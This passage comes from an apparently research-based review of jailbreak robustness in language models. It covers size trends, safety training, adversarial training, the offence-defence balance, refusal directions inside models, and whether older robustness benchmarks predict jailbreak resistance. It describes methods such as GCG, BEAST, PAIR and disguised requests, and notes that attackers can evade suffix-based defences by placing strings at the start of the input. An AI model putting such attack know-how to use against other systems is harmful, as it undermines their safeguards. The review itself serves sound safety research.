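|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 5.8% | 19.8% |
| 3 billion | 18.2% | 51.2% |
| 7 billion | 18.8% | 57.8% |
| 14 billion | 16.4% | 71.6% |
| 32 billion | 9.5% | 26.4% |

With 169 attacks per model, chance could move each figure by about seven points either way, far too little to explain the jump to 71.6% or the drop after it. Google's Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, with 24.4% at 1 billion parameters, 65.4% at 12 billion and 37.4% at 27 billion. A newer Qwen family peaked at 9 billion parameters.

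Pal tested some of the same models as Wu and colleagues but ranked them in the opposite order. Pal found the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model easier to jailbreak than the 7-billion-parameter one, while Wu and colleagues found it harder. They also disagreed about which of the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models was easier to jailbreak.

Some of this reversal may come from the judges. Pal's judge sometimes counted a confused reply as a success if it contained harmful fragments, which makes weak models look less safe. The judges in *JailBound* saw the reply but not the request, so they presumably rated most confused or irrelevant replies as safe. But Pal's correction for unclear replies only makes the two Qwen2.5 models equal, so something else must explain why the larger one does worse.

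### Small models that miss the request

A jailbreak often disguises its request in a story, a code or an unusual format, which a weak model may fail to interpret. For example, Yi and colleagues found that TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, gave harmful replies to 63.8% of plain requests, but to only 8.9% when an attack spelled out the key word as a picture made of typed characters. The model hadn't detected the danger, but it mostly produced meaningless phrases, which the judge classified as harmless.

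Pal cites Yi and colleagues for the view that safety improves with size, which they do conclude from their models taken together. Within two families, however, larger models were easier to jailbreak in their results. As Qwen2.5 grew from 0.5 to 1.5 and then 3 billion parameters, the success rate of plain requests fell from 7.9% to 1.3% and 0.8%, but the average success rate of jailbreaks rose from 34.3% to 41.9% and 50.4%. Jailbreaks also succeeded about three times as often on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 as on the 1-billion one.

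Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested the idea on 59 models with up to 5 billion parameters, using 12 attacks and 70 harmful questions. The rank correlation between model size and average attack success was +0.11, where 0 means no relationship and +1 means that success always rises with size. It was +0.44 for AutoDAN and +0.50 for another attack that wraps the request in a long, meaningful template. A separate model rated how relevant the replies were to the harmful question. The model families that seemed to resist complicated attacks best gave the least relevant replies, as one would expect if they had lost track of the request.

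Pal also cites one of their comparisons as evidence that larger models are safer. StableLM with 1.6 billion parameters complied with 75.7% of plain harmful questions, compared with 18.6% for the version with 12 billion. But the long template succeeded more often against the larger model (94.3%) than against the smaller one (80.0%).

A simple calculation shows how one mechanism could produce all these patterns. Let u be the probability that a model understands a disguised request, and r the probability that it refuses a request it has understood. The attack then succeeds with probability

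u(1 − r).

Suppose that u and r both rise with model size. Using invented values, the success rate is 36% for a small model with u = 0.4 and r = 0.1, 63% for a medium one with u = 0.9 and r = 0.3, and 25% for a large one with u = 1 and r = 0.75. Success in *JailBound* rises and falls in roughly this way. A plain request is easy to understand, so u is close to 1 at every size and success falls as r rises.

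Nobody has measured u and r separately, and Wu and colleagues stress that they did not test whether comprehension caused their pattern. This explanation also doesn't account for the dip at 1.5 billion parameters, but it does explain why the results below about 10 billion parameters depend so heavily on the attack. Above that size, models presumably understand most jailbreaks, so any further change has to come mainly from refusal.

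### Same size, different training

How well a model refuses harmful requests depends on more than its size. DeepSeek made one of its models by training Llama 3 8B on the output of its reasoning model. The number of parameters stayed the same, but in Yi and colleagues' tests the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from 5.9% to 47.4%. They suspect that the new training data contained too little about safety.

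Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in MiniCPM, a 2-billion-parameter model. On average, 41.7% of attacks succeeded against a version trained only on examples of good replies. After further training on preferences between replies, the rate rose to 60.5%. Meade and colleagues saw the reverse with GCG, which preference-trained models resisted best. The content of the preferences probably matters, since training that rewards only helpfulness doesn't teach a model to refuse.

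Changes in training can therefore matter as much as large changes in size. If a company puts more safety work into its flagship than into its smaller models, attacks will succeed less often on the larger model even if the extra parameters contribute nothing. This could explain much of Pal's result. It could also explain why the largest Qwen in HarmBench was more vulnerable to human-written templates than the smallest, while Pal found that attack success fell steeply with size in a later generation of Qwen. Ganguli and colleagues came closest to ruling out this explanation because they trained every size by the same method, but the preference model still changed.

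### Templates and budgets

Pal suggests that the conflict with HarmBench may come partly from using fixed templates instead of attacks that adapt to the model. This sounds plausible because developers can train their models on published templates, but HarmBench's results for Qwen show the opposite pattern. Fixed templates worked better on the largest model, and AutoDAN worked worse. In *JailBound*, attacks on Qwen2.5 succeeded most often at medium sizes even before the search had adapted any prompts.

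The choice of templates and settings may matter more than model size. In tests by Wang and colleagues, human-written templates succeeded 7.4% of the time on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, compared with 65.6% for Pal's templates. The two experiments also differed in their judges and in how the model chose its words. This 58-point gap on a single model is larger than the 48-point gap between Pal's smallest and largest Llamas, so combining results from different studies is a poor way to find a size trend.

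A flat trend can also mean that the attack nearly always works, as with Ni and colleagues' attack on BERT. *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (2026), for example, reports success rates of 99%, 96% and 97% on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports a final success rate of 100% on each of the 40 models tested, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The attack generally needed more rounds of search on larger models. On Qwen2.5, the average rose from 1.95 rounds at 0.5 billion parameters to 55.61 at 32 billion. Model family and safety training also affected the number of rounds.

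These results support the older expectation that size alone would not stop every attack, but not the stronger claim that size makes no difference. Even DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, complied with 12.0% of Pal's requests in templates. An attacker limited to ten rounds would probably have found the largest Qwen2.5 much harder to break than the smallest, while one with no limit could break both.

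## The Pythia and Qwen experiment on model size and attack effort

Most studies of model size compare models that also differ in training, or use a single attack budget that may suit some sizes better than others. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) reduced both problems in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by attacking many sizes of model from two families at many levels of effort. Most of the models were classifiers, but some were chat models responding to harmful questions. Both kinds faced the same type of attack, so the experiment gives some idea of whether results about label flips also hold for refusals.

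### Models, tasks and attacks

Pythia is a family of ten language models trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text that differ in little except size. The last layer of a language model normally scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. Howe and colleagues replaced it with a layer that scores only two labels, then fine-tuned each model on 20,000 labelled examples. The resulting classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The team did the same with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, whose training data Alibaba has not released.

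Pythia had six tasks, and Qwen2.5 had the first four:

- Spam: is this email spam?
- IMDB: is this film review positive?
- Helpful: in which of two conversations is an assistant more helpful?
- Harmless: in which of two conversations is an assistant more harmless?
- PasswordMatch: are these two passwords the same?
- WordLength: which of these two words is longer?

For the refusal task, the team asked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 harmful questions from the StrongREJECT dataset. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each reply answered the question.

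All three attacks add meaningless tokens to the end of the input. RandomToken tries sets of ten random tokens until one set works or the budget runs out. GCG, the suffix search from 2023, repeatedly uses gradients to improve a suffix of ten tokens. In this experiment it made a separate suffix for every input. BEAST, a black-box attack, builds a suffix of 25 tokens from left to right. At each position it extends each of seven candidate suffixes in seven ways and keeps the best seven of the 49 results.

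A spam email with gibberish added is still spam, so the dispute over whether TextFooler's substitutions changed a text's meaning mostly doesn't apply to these attacks. In the password and word-length tasks, the prompt includes an instruction to ignore whatever follows. For the other tasks, the researchers checked a random sample by hand.

They counted an attack as a success only if the model had responded correctly before it. On the refusal task, this meant testing each model only on questions it had originally refused. Without an attack, the smallest Qwen2.5 refused just 55.6% of the harmful questions, compared with 98.1% for the largest. Without this rule, many of the small model's ordinary failures would have counted as jailbreaks.

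### Size without safety training

On IMDB, size seemed to help Pythia a great deal. GCG's median success rate was almost 100% against the smallest classifier and under 20% against the largest. On Spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no apparent difference.

Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat harder to fool on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam, and the result on Helpful was unclear. Differences between sizes were generally smaller than in Pythia, partly because the range of sizes was narrower. Howe and colleagues also suspect that Qwen2.5's huge training set, much of it written by larger models, gave the small models some of the strengths of larger ones.

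These success rates don't show which tasks are easiest to attack, because GCG ran for ten steps on Spam, IMDB and PasswordMatch but only two on the other tasks. The team chose these numbers to keep the rates away from 0% and 100%. Helpful and Harmless were also hard without any attack. No model reached 75% accuracy on either, and guessing gives 50%, so many of the correct answers were probably close calls that a weak attack can reverse.

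Chance also had a large effect. For an earlier account of the project, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), the team separately fine-tuned copies of Pythia models saved during the last 3% of pre-training. Copies of the same model often differed widely in how easy they were to fool. The team concluded that this chance variation could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase.

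This is a problem for many comparisons of two or three model sizes. BERT-large is only about three times as big as BERT-base, for example, so a modest gap between them could easily be luck. Fine-tuning each model several times helps, but it can't remove luck in pre-training, which developers usually run only once for each size.

The results were most consistent on the refusal task, where each larger Qwen2.5 chat model resisted GCG better than the one below it. The test was probably also harder for the large models, because they were attacked on nearly all the questions, while the smallest was attacked only on the half or so it had refused, presumably the most blatantly harmful ones.

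Howe and colleagues attribute this trend to safety training, which the chat models had received and the classifiers had not. They suggest that larger models learn more from the same safety training. This explanation fits their results for classifiers that they trained against attacks, but they did not test it on the chat models, and Alibaba may have trained some sizes more thoroughly than others. The trend also does not hold for every attack, since Pal ranked small and medium Qwen2.5 chat models in the opposite order from Wu and colleagues.

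### Paying for a stronger attack

A single attack success rate depends on when the attacker gives up. Howe and colleagues therefore measured how success grew as the attacker spent more computation. Let ρ be the success rate and κ the amount of computation. They summarised the relationship with a straight line:

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a log₁₀ κ + b.

The fraction on the left is the odds of success, so the odds grow in proportion to κ^a. If a = 0.5, four times as much computation doubles the odds. An attack that worked 10% of the time, at odds of 1 to 9, would then work about 18% of the time, at odds of 2 to 9. Another fourfold increase would bring it to 31%.

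Attack success rose smoothly in this way for both families and all three attacks. The value of a was usually lower for larger models, so extra effort increased success less. BEAST on Spam was an exception, as extra effort increased success more for larger models in both families.

Every step of GCG runs the target model many times, and running a model with ten times as many parameters takes about ten times as much computation. A larger model would therefore take more computation to attack even if the attack succeeded after the same number of steps. To allow for this, Howe and colleagues divided the attacker's computation by the computation used to pre-train the model. They also counted steps directly. Larger Pythia models generally took more steps to fool, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number.

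### Adversarial training

The team then trained the classifiers on successful attacks, using Pythia models of every size and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each round had four steps:

1. Attack 200 ordinary training examples with GCG, searching against the current version of the model, and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples, of which at most 800 come from the pool and the rest are ordinary text. Favour attacks that are recent or that the model handles badly.
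3. Train the model on these examples with their correct labels.
4. Save a copy for testing, and start the next round with a stronger attack.

On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, after the team had made only 1,000 attacked examples. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

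Size now had a much steadier effect than it had on the undefended classifiers. Larger models were more sample-efficient, meaning they needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness. But they were less compute-efficient, because each example took more computation to find and train on, and the total was higher despite the smaller number of examples. A developer may care most about sample efficiency if people have to write the attacks by hand. If a program can generate attacks easily, computation is the main constraint.

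*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) used the project's published data to estimate both effects. It covered eight sizes of Pythia, up to 2.6 billion parameters, on the Spam task. The target was an attack success rate of 10% or less, with little loss of accuracy. For a model with N parameters, the computation needed to reach the target grew roughly as N^0.60, while the number of training examples needed fell as N^−0.42.

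| | Effect of a tenfold larger model |
|---|---|
| Training examples needed | 0.38 times as many |
| Computation needed for the defence | 4.0 times as much |
| Computation used in pre-training | 10 times as much |
| Defence as a share of pre-training | 0.40 times as large |

So the defence needs more compute as models grow, but the increase is slower than that of pre-training. Canale estimates that the defence used about 0.3% as much compute as pre-training at the smallest model size and about 0.03% at the largest. The 95% interval for the first exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the whole interval is below 1.

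The training schedule makes the sample-efficiency result harder to interpret. To keep computation similar across sizes, the team trained the smallest Pythia for 60 rounds and the largest for only five. For both, the attack used in training grew from 8 steps to 64. By round five, the largest model was training on 64-step attacks, while the smallest was still on attacks of about 13 steps. Some of the large models' faster progress could therefore come from better training examples. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because larger models also learned faster in the 2024 version, where the training attack had ten steps.

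Adversarial training made models of all sizes more robust at similar rates. Large models that started out more robust stayed ahead, but the gap did not widen.

### When the attack changes

So far, the attacker had used the method that the model trained against, but a real attacker can choose another.

Training on GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. Training on a weaker attack gave less protection against a stronger one. When Howe and colleagues trained Pythia on random tokens and then attacked with GCG, the success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and the larger models gained less. The 2024 account had reported the opposite, that only the larger models gained much. The team had changed both the training schedule and the test in between, so it is hard to know which result is more typical.

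They also moved the meaningless string from the end of the text to 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly with training, and some stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no model of any size reliably resisted it. The team ran this test only once per model because it takes a lot of compute, but the failure was large.

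A plausible explanation is that the models had partly learned to discount strange text near the end of the input, which is different from learning to classify emails correctly whatever else they contain. A chat user can usually put text anywhere in a message, so an attacker who suspects a developer has trained against suffixes can try a prefix.

### Offence, defence and scale

Both sides can spend more, and the attacker's advantage depends on how their spending compares. For each model, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation D that went into adversarial training against the computation A that an attacker would then need to succeed on 2% of inputs. On logarithmic axes the points lie near a straight line, so that approximately

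A = cD^s,

where s is the slope of the line and c sets its height. If s were 1, doubling the defence would double the cost of the attack. The slopes were below 1 for every size they studied, so if both sides double their spending, the attacker gains.

Take a small model with s = 0.5 and c = 1. The units and values here are invented.

| Model | Defence, D | Attack needed, A |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 10 |
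| Small, with twice the defence | 200 | 14 |
| Larger (c = 3), with the same doubled defence | 200 | 42 |

If the developer of the small model doubles the defence from 100 units to 200, an attacker using 10 units needs only 4 more to keep the same success rate. An attacker who also doubles, to 20, will succeed more often than before. But if the developer moves to a larger model at the same time, the attack takes more than four times as much effort, although the defence has still only doubled.

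This is why Howe and colleagues think defenders might have the advantage in the long run. For any one model, the attacker gains when both sides put in more effort. But larger models had higher lines in their plots, so a developer who keeps moving to larger models might increase the effort needed for an attack faster than the effort needed for the defence.

The argument depends on the trend continuing beyond 12 billion parameters. The plots count adversarial training as defence compute but leave out the much larger amount needed to pre-train a bigger model. Part of the rise in attack compute comes from the larger model needing more compute to run, which also burdens the developer and every honest user. The comparison is also between growth rates, not totals, and the developer's figure covers defending the whole model while the attacker's covers a single input.

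The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attacker placed the string away from the end of the text. A better search method than GCG would reduce the effort needed to attack models of every size, although the team notes that a more efficient way to find training examples would also help defenders. Larger models are also more attractive targets because they can do more for an attacker.

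### The case for treating refusal as classification

Howe and colleagues mainly studied classifiers because classification tasks have correct answers and small models can do them. They could therefore compare model sizes across three orders of magnitude. Whether the results apply to jailbreaks depends on how similar refusing a request is to assigning a label.

Research on models' internal workings gives some support for the comparison. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified the refusal direction v that Ball and colleagues later used to study suffixes. Researchers can score a prompt by how far its activations lie along such a direction. If h(x) is the list of activations for prompt x, the score is

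s(x) = h(x) · v,

and in the simplest version of the theory the model refuses whenever s(x) exceeds some threshold. Refusal would then be a two-way classification, as the suffix results suggested.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found behaviour that fits this theory fairly well. They gave three chat models harmful requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% in languages that are common online, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in rarer ones, such as Yoruba and Khmer. The models still seemed to detect harm in most of the other languages, since a direction calculated from the common ones separated harmful from harmless requests there.

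The scores had shifted downwards. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 5 and that in English harmful requests average 8 and harmless ones 2. In Yoruba the averages might be 4 and 0. The two groups are still distinct, but most of the harmful requests now fall below the threshold. When Aziz and colleagues artificially raised the scores, the models often began to refuse again, though they still complied with some harmful requests.

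Models refuse for many reasons besides harm, such as missing information or a request for something they can't do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, calculated directions for eleven kinds of prompt and found that they differed considerably. But strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making a model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording and style of its refusals. When the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined some requests for other reasons, so one direction doesn't account for all refusals.

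A simple classifier can also predict refusals from a model's internal state. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained one on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and reported high accuracy. However, its examples of refusal were all harmful prompts and its examples of non-refusal were all harmless ones, so the accuracy could partly come from detecting harmful subjects rather than predicting what the model would do.

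### Recognising harm and refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's activations at two points in a prompt. At the end of the user's request, harmful requests grouped together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the whole prompt, just before the reply, requests grouped by whether the model was about to refuse them.

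They tested this by altering the model's activations for harmless requests and asking it whether each request could cause harm. Moving the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to make the model answer yes. Moving them along the refusal direction usually left its answer unchanged, although the same change made it refuse ordinary harmless requests. Some jailbreaks also weakened the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal strong.

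Two later studies found a similar separation. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined one model and found that the signal for harm was strongest in the middle layers, while the change that produced a refusal grew in the late layers and pointed in an almost unrelated direction. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverged most in the late layers of a Llama model, and it found similar patterns in other model families.

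A chat model can contain an accurate signal that a request is harmful and still answer it. This cannot happen with a spam filter, because its label is its output. Comparing these jailbreaks to a label flip therefore works only if the label is "refuse" or "answer", not "harmful" or "harmless". This narrower comparison still supports Howe and colleagues' approach, because GCG targets the opening of the reply and so affects whether the model refuses or answers. But training a model to recognise harmful requests more accurately might do little to stop such an attack.

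### What two labels leave out

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, and that a model without safety training can appear safe if its reply merely begins with a refusal. A refusal therefore resembles a classifier's choice between two labels, except that a chat model keeps writing after it has chosen, and its reply can change course.

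Some replies also fall between the two labels. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) sorts replies into complete refusals, partial refusals, direct answers and failures (irrelevant or nonsensical replies). Howe and colleagues' judge had to count every partial refusal as either a successful attack or a failed one.

Even a plain refusal can be hard for a program to recognise. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared two automatic methods with human labels on 50 replies to harmful instructions. Searching for typical refusal phrases gave the right label 68% of the time and missed nearly two-thirds of the refusals. A safety model was right 86% of the time.

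Some developers have also stopped training for a strict choice between refusing and answering. For GPT-5, OpenAI described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) how it rewards helpful replies and penalises unsafe ones according to how serious the harm would be, rather than teaching the model to judge whether a user's intent is acceptable. A model trained this way may answer a borderline question in general terms and leave out the dangerous details. An attacker then has to get a more specific reply, and there may be no clear point where the model switches from refusing to complying.

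Every attack in the Pythia and Qwen experiment also used a single message, so the experiment did not test splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking questions across several messages. A classifier may label every message in such a conversation correctly, so it is not clear that a larger classifier or more training on suffixes would help.

Even when an attack is confined to one message, the effect of model size can depend on the type of attack. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen2.5 chat models with GCG, PAIR (in which another language model rewrites the request) and a set of ready-made jailbreak templates. Each attack could query the model up to ten times per request.

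| Parameters | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% |

The results in the GCG column are consistent with Howe and colleagues' finding that larger chat models in this family resist suffixes better. The other two attacks worked almost every time at all three sizes. They may be too strong to reveal a difference between the models, but the largest model's size would still give its users little protection against them.

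Ehghaghi and colleagues also estimated the computation needed to succeed on half the requests. It rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest for GCG, but only 2.8-fold for the templates. These ratios exaggerate the difference in robustness. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, which accounts for most of the increase for GCG. The computation for the template attack includes running an 8-billion-parameter judge, which uses far more computation than the smallest target and roughly the same amount whichever model is attacked.

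The success rates are easier to interpret, although they count a vague harmful answer the same as a useful one. For suffix attacks, the adversarially trained classifiers predicted the chat models' trend better than the undefended ones. Neither group was tested on attacks like PAIR or the templates, so the steady improvement with size on the refusal task is weak evidence about attacks written in ordinary language.

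## Whether older robustness scores identify the models that resist jailbreaks

If the same quality helped models resist both label flips and jailbreaks, the chat assistants with the highest AdvGLUE scores would have been the hardest to jailbreak. No published study seems to have tested this by running both kinds of attack on the same chat models and comparing the rankings. Matching AdvGLUE scores from one study with jailbreak rates from another wouldn't settle the question, because success rates from different studies are hard to compare, as Maple and colleagues point out.

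*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing whether older robustness scores predict jailbreak resistance. It examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. Among the chat models tested, scores on the older robustness benchmarks rose with general ability, but resistance to jailbreaks did not.

### General ability as a yardstick

Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, with between half a billion and 180 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks of skills such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then gave each benchmark a weight. If z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores and w₁ to w₁₂ the weights, then

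capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂.

The method chooses the weights that spread the models out as much as possible. The resulting single number captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' scores and ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen1.5 to 4.85 for Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B.

The team then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each robustness test, expressed as a percentage. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. They did the same with pre-training computation, which they could estimate for 21 of the models.

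Three of the tests, ANLI, AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, are label-flip benchmarks. AdvGLUE++ comes from *DecodingTrust* (2023) and consists of word-level attacks optimised against Vicuna and two similar models. The other three tests use jailbreaks: 1,405 human-written templates, GCG suffixes, and TAP, in which a language model writes and refines prompts along several branches.

| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
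|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| GCG | −28.4% | −9.2% |

AdvGLUE tracked the capability score slightly better than MATH did (61.5%), although MATH is one of the twelve benchmarks that make up the score.

Ranking chat models by AdvGLUE score largely ranks them by general capability, and the adversarial changes to the text have little to do with this. Scores on the ordinary GLUE tasks behind AdvGLUE already had a 61.7% correlation with capability. AdvGLUE correlated more strongly with capability than unaltered GLUE did on five of six test sets, while AdvGLUE++ correlated less strongly on five of six. The exception for AdvGLUE++ was duplicate questions, where its correlation was 74.2%, compared with 47.3% for the unaltered questions.

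### What the minus signs mean

The negative correlations mean that more capable models resisted jailbreaks somewhat less well, because Ren and colleagues redefined every measure so that a higher score meant a safer model. For jailbreaks, the score was the share of attacks that failed. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, reverse this result when they cite it, saying that attack success fell with capability. They did find that pattern in their own experiment.

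The trend is weak. With 26 models, two unrelated rankings would show a correlation stronger than 39% in either direction about one time in twenty, and only the correlation for TAP exceeds that. The choice of models may also have produced some of the trend. The 47-billion-parameter Mixtral, which had no specific safety training, ranks fourth in capability, while the heavily red-teamed Llama 2 7B ranks twentieth.

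Ren and colleagues also tested 27 base models, which had no chat or safety training. The correlations were much stronger for these models, at −79.2% for human-written jailbreaks, −78.7% for TAP and −61.5% for GCG. Base models have no trained refusals for a jailbreak to overcome, so the small ones probably look resistant only because they fail to produce a relevant answer, as some small chat models do.

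### How well could the old scores have predicted?

Ren and colleagues compared each test with capability, but did not compare the tests with each other. Their figures still put limits on the answer. If one test has a correlation of a with capability and another has a correlation of b, the correlation between the two tests must lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

For AdvGLUE and TAP, a is 0.655 and b is −0.428, so the correlation between them was somewhere from −0.96 to 0.40. If the two had nothing in common apart from their links to capability, it would be ab, or −0.28. The highest possible values for each pair are:

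| | Human-written jailbreaks | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| AdvGLUE | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| AdvGLUE++ | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

Among these models, ANLI was at most a weak guide to jailbreak resistance, and AdvGLUE was at most a moderate one. AdvGLUE++ might have been a fairly good one. All the lower limits are below −0.75, so the models that were easiest to jailbreak might also have scored highest on any of the three.

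These limits hold only for the models and attacks in the study. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the jailbreaks were transfer attacks. Attacks developed separately for each model might have produced a different ranking.

### AdvGLUE scores of newer assistants

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) ran both versions of AdvGLUE on newer chat models. They also gave the models six sets of harmful or provocative prompts and had automated judges decide whether the replies were safe. The table shows the average percentage of correct labels on each version of AdvGLUE and the average percentage of safe replies.

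| Model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 76.8 | 57.6 | 96.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.6 | 55.8 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 | 74.8 | 55.2 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1 | 54.1 | 96.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3 | 46.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.2 | 33.2 | 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 29.4 | 16.2 | 95.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, retrained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 10.1 | 5.7 | 84.5 |

The best model that Wang and colleagues tested in 2021 scored 60.86 on the full AdvGLUE test set. When Deniz and colleagues tested the leading assistants of early 2025 on a smaller set of 576 old attacks, the assistants still mislabelled about a quarter of them. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ.

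The lowest scores probably have little to do with models being fooled. The retrained Qwen2.5 got every example wrong on two AdvGLUE tasks with only two possible answers, where guessing would score about 50%. The prompts asked for an exact word such as "positive", and a program then looked for the label in the reply. A reasoning model that writes at length may often fail that check. The same model classified only 30.5% of film reviews correctly when the researchers had changed only their style, with no adversary involved. *DecodingTrust* handled this better when it tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE, because it also reported accuracy on the original texts and how much accuracy dropped on the adversarial ones.

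Deniz and colleagues did not correlate robustness with safety, but their averages for 15 models give a rank correlation of 0.57. Much of this apparent support for the older scores comes from four models that are retrained versions of other models and did poorly on both measures. Without them, the correlation is 0.20, which is too low to be much evidence of a link with only 11 models.

The safety tests also used fixed sets of prompts, and most contained harmful requests or provocations without a jailbreak. Such tests can make a model look safe even when it is vulnerable to jailbreaks. Llama 3.2 1B gave almost as many safe replies as GPT-4o on these tests, but it complied with about two-thirds of Pal's requests when they were placed in jailbreak templates.

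*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found the same problem when it added jailbreaks to a test of direct harmful prompts, and the safety rankings changed substantially. Llama models had looked robust on the direct prompts, but their attack success rates rose at least several-fold under jailbreaks. Claude models remained robust, and in some cases their rates fell. Results on direct harmful prompts were therefore an unreliable guide to jailbreak resistance, even though refusing such prompts has much more in common with resisting jailbreaks than labelling film reviews does.

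### Fixed tests and fresh attacks

Ren and colleagues suggest that static benchmarks are more likely than dynamic attacks to measure capability. Their clearest example is from image recognition, where scores on ImageNet-A, a fixed collection of photographs that classifiers often mislabel, had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy. Robustness to PGD, an attack that uses gradients to search for a small change to each picture, had a correlation of −41.8%. But they measured the first correlation on ordinary models and the second on adversarially trained models, so some of the difference may come from the models.

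The distinction doesn't fit their language results well, because the jailbreak prompts were as fixed as AdvGLUE's examples. Even harmful requests with no attack gave a correlation of only −18.2%. The difference more likely arises because a model has to read well to choose the right label on AdvGLUE, but can pass a jailbreak test by failing to comply for any reason.

A fixed test also becomes outdated. ANLI's examples were written to fool BERT and RoBERTa, but for a chat model built years later they are mostly hard questions. Ren and colleagues think ANLI may once have measured something distinct from overall performance but now barely does.

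A fair test of the older robustness scores would require running a new label-flip search and a new jailbreak search against each of a large group of chat models, then comparing models of similar capability.

### Is there one kind of robustness?

Even safety tests can give conflicting results. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested up to 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability with a method from educational testing that accounts for which questions the model passes, how hard each question is, and how well each question separates strong models from weak ones. They then compared the estimates for 134 models across the benchmarks.

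Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had correlations of about −0.7 with a test of whether models answer harmless requests that look dangerous, so they partly reward models for refusing almost anything. How strictly a model refused was almost unrelated to how truthful it was. A single underlying ability explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. The eight benchmarks did not include a label-flip test, but if a model's safety scores have this little in common, an older score on film reviews is unlikely to be a good substitute for them.

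Results are similar for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared agent-safety benchmarks and found a median correlation of only 0.22 between them.

The most recent test of robustness to altered text also concerns agents. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, took 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, one of professional office work and one of software tools. They altered one part of what the agent was given: the user's request, the written procedure, the notes from earlier work or the description of a tool. Each change removed something, added something irrelevant or introduced an error, but left the task solvable. If C is a model's score on the original tasks and P its score on the altered ones, its relative loss is

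100 × (C − P) / C.

Ten leading models lost an average of 21.8% on office work and 26.4% on software tools. More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was too weak to rule out chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored one point apart on a capability index, yet on office work Pro lost 4.4% and Flash lost 46.6%.

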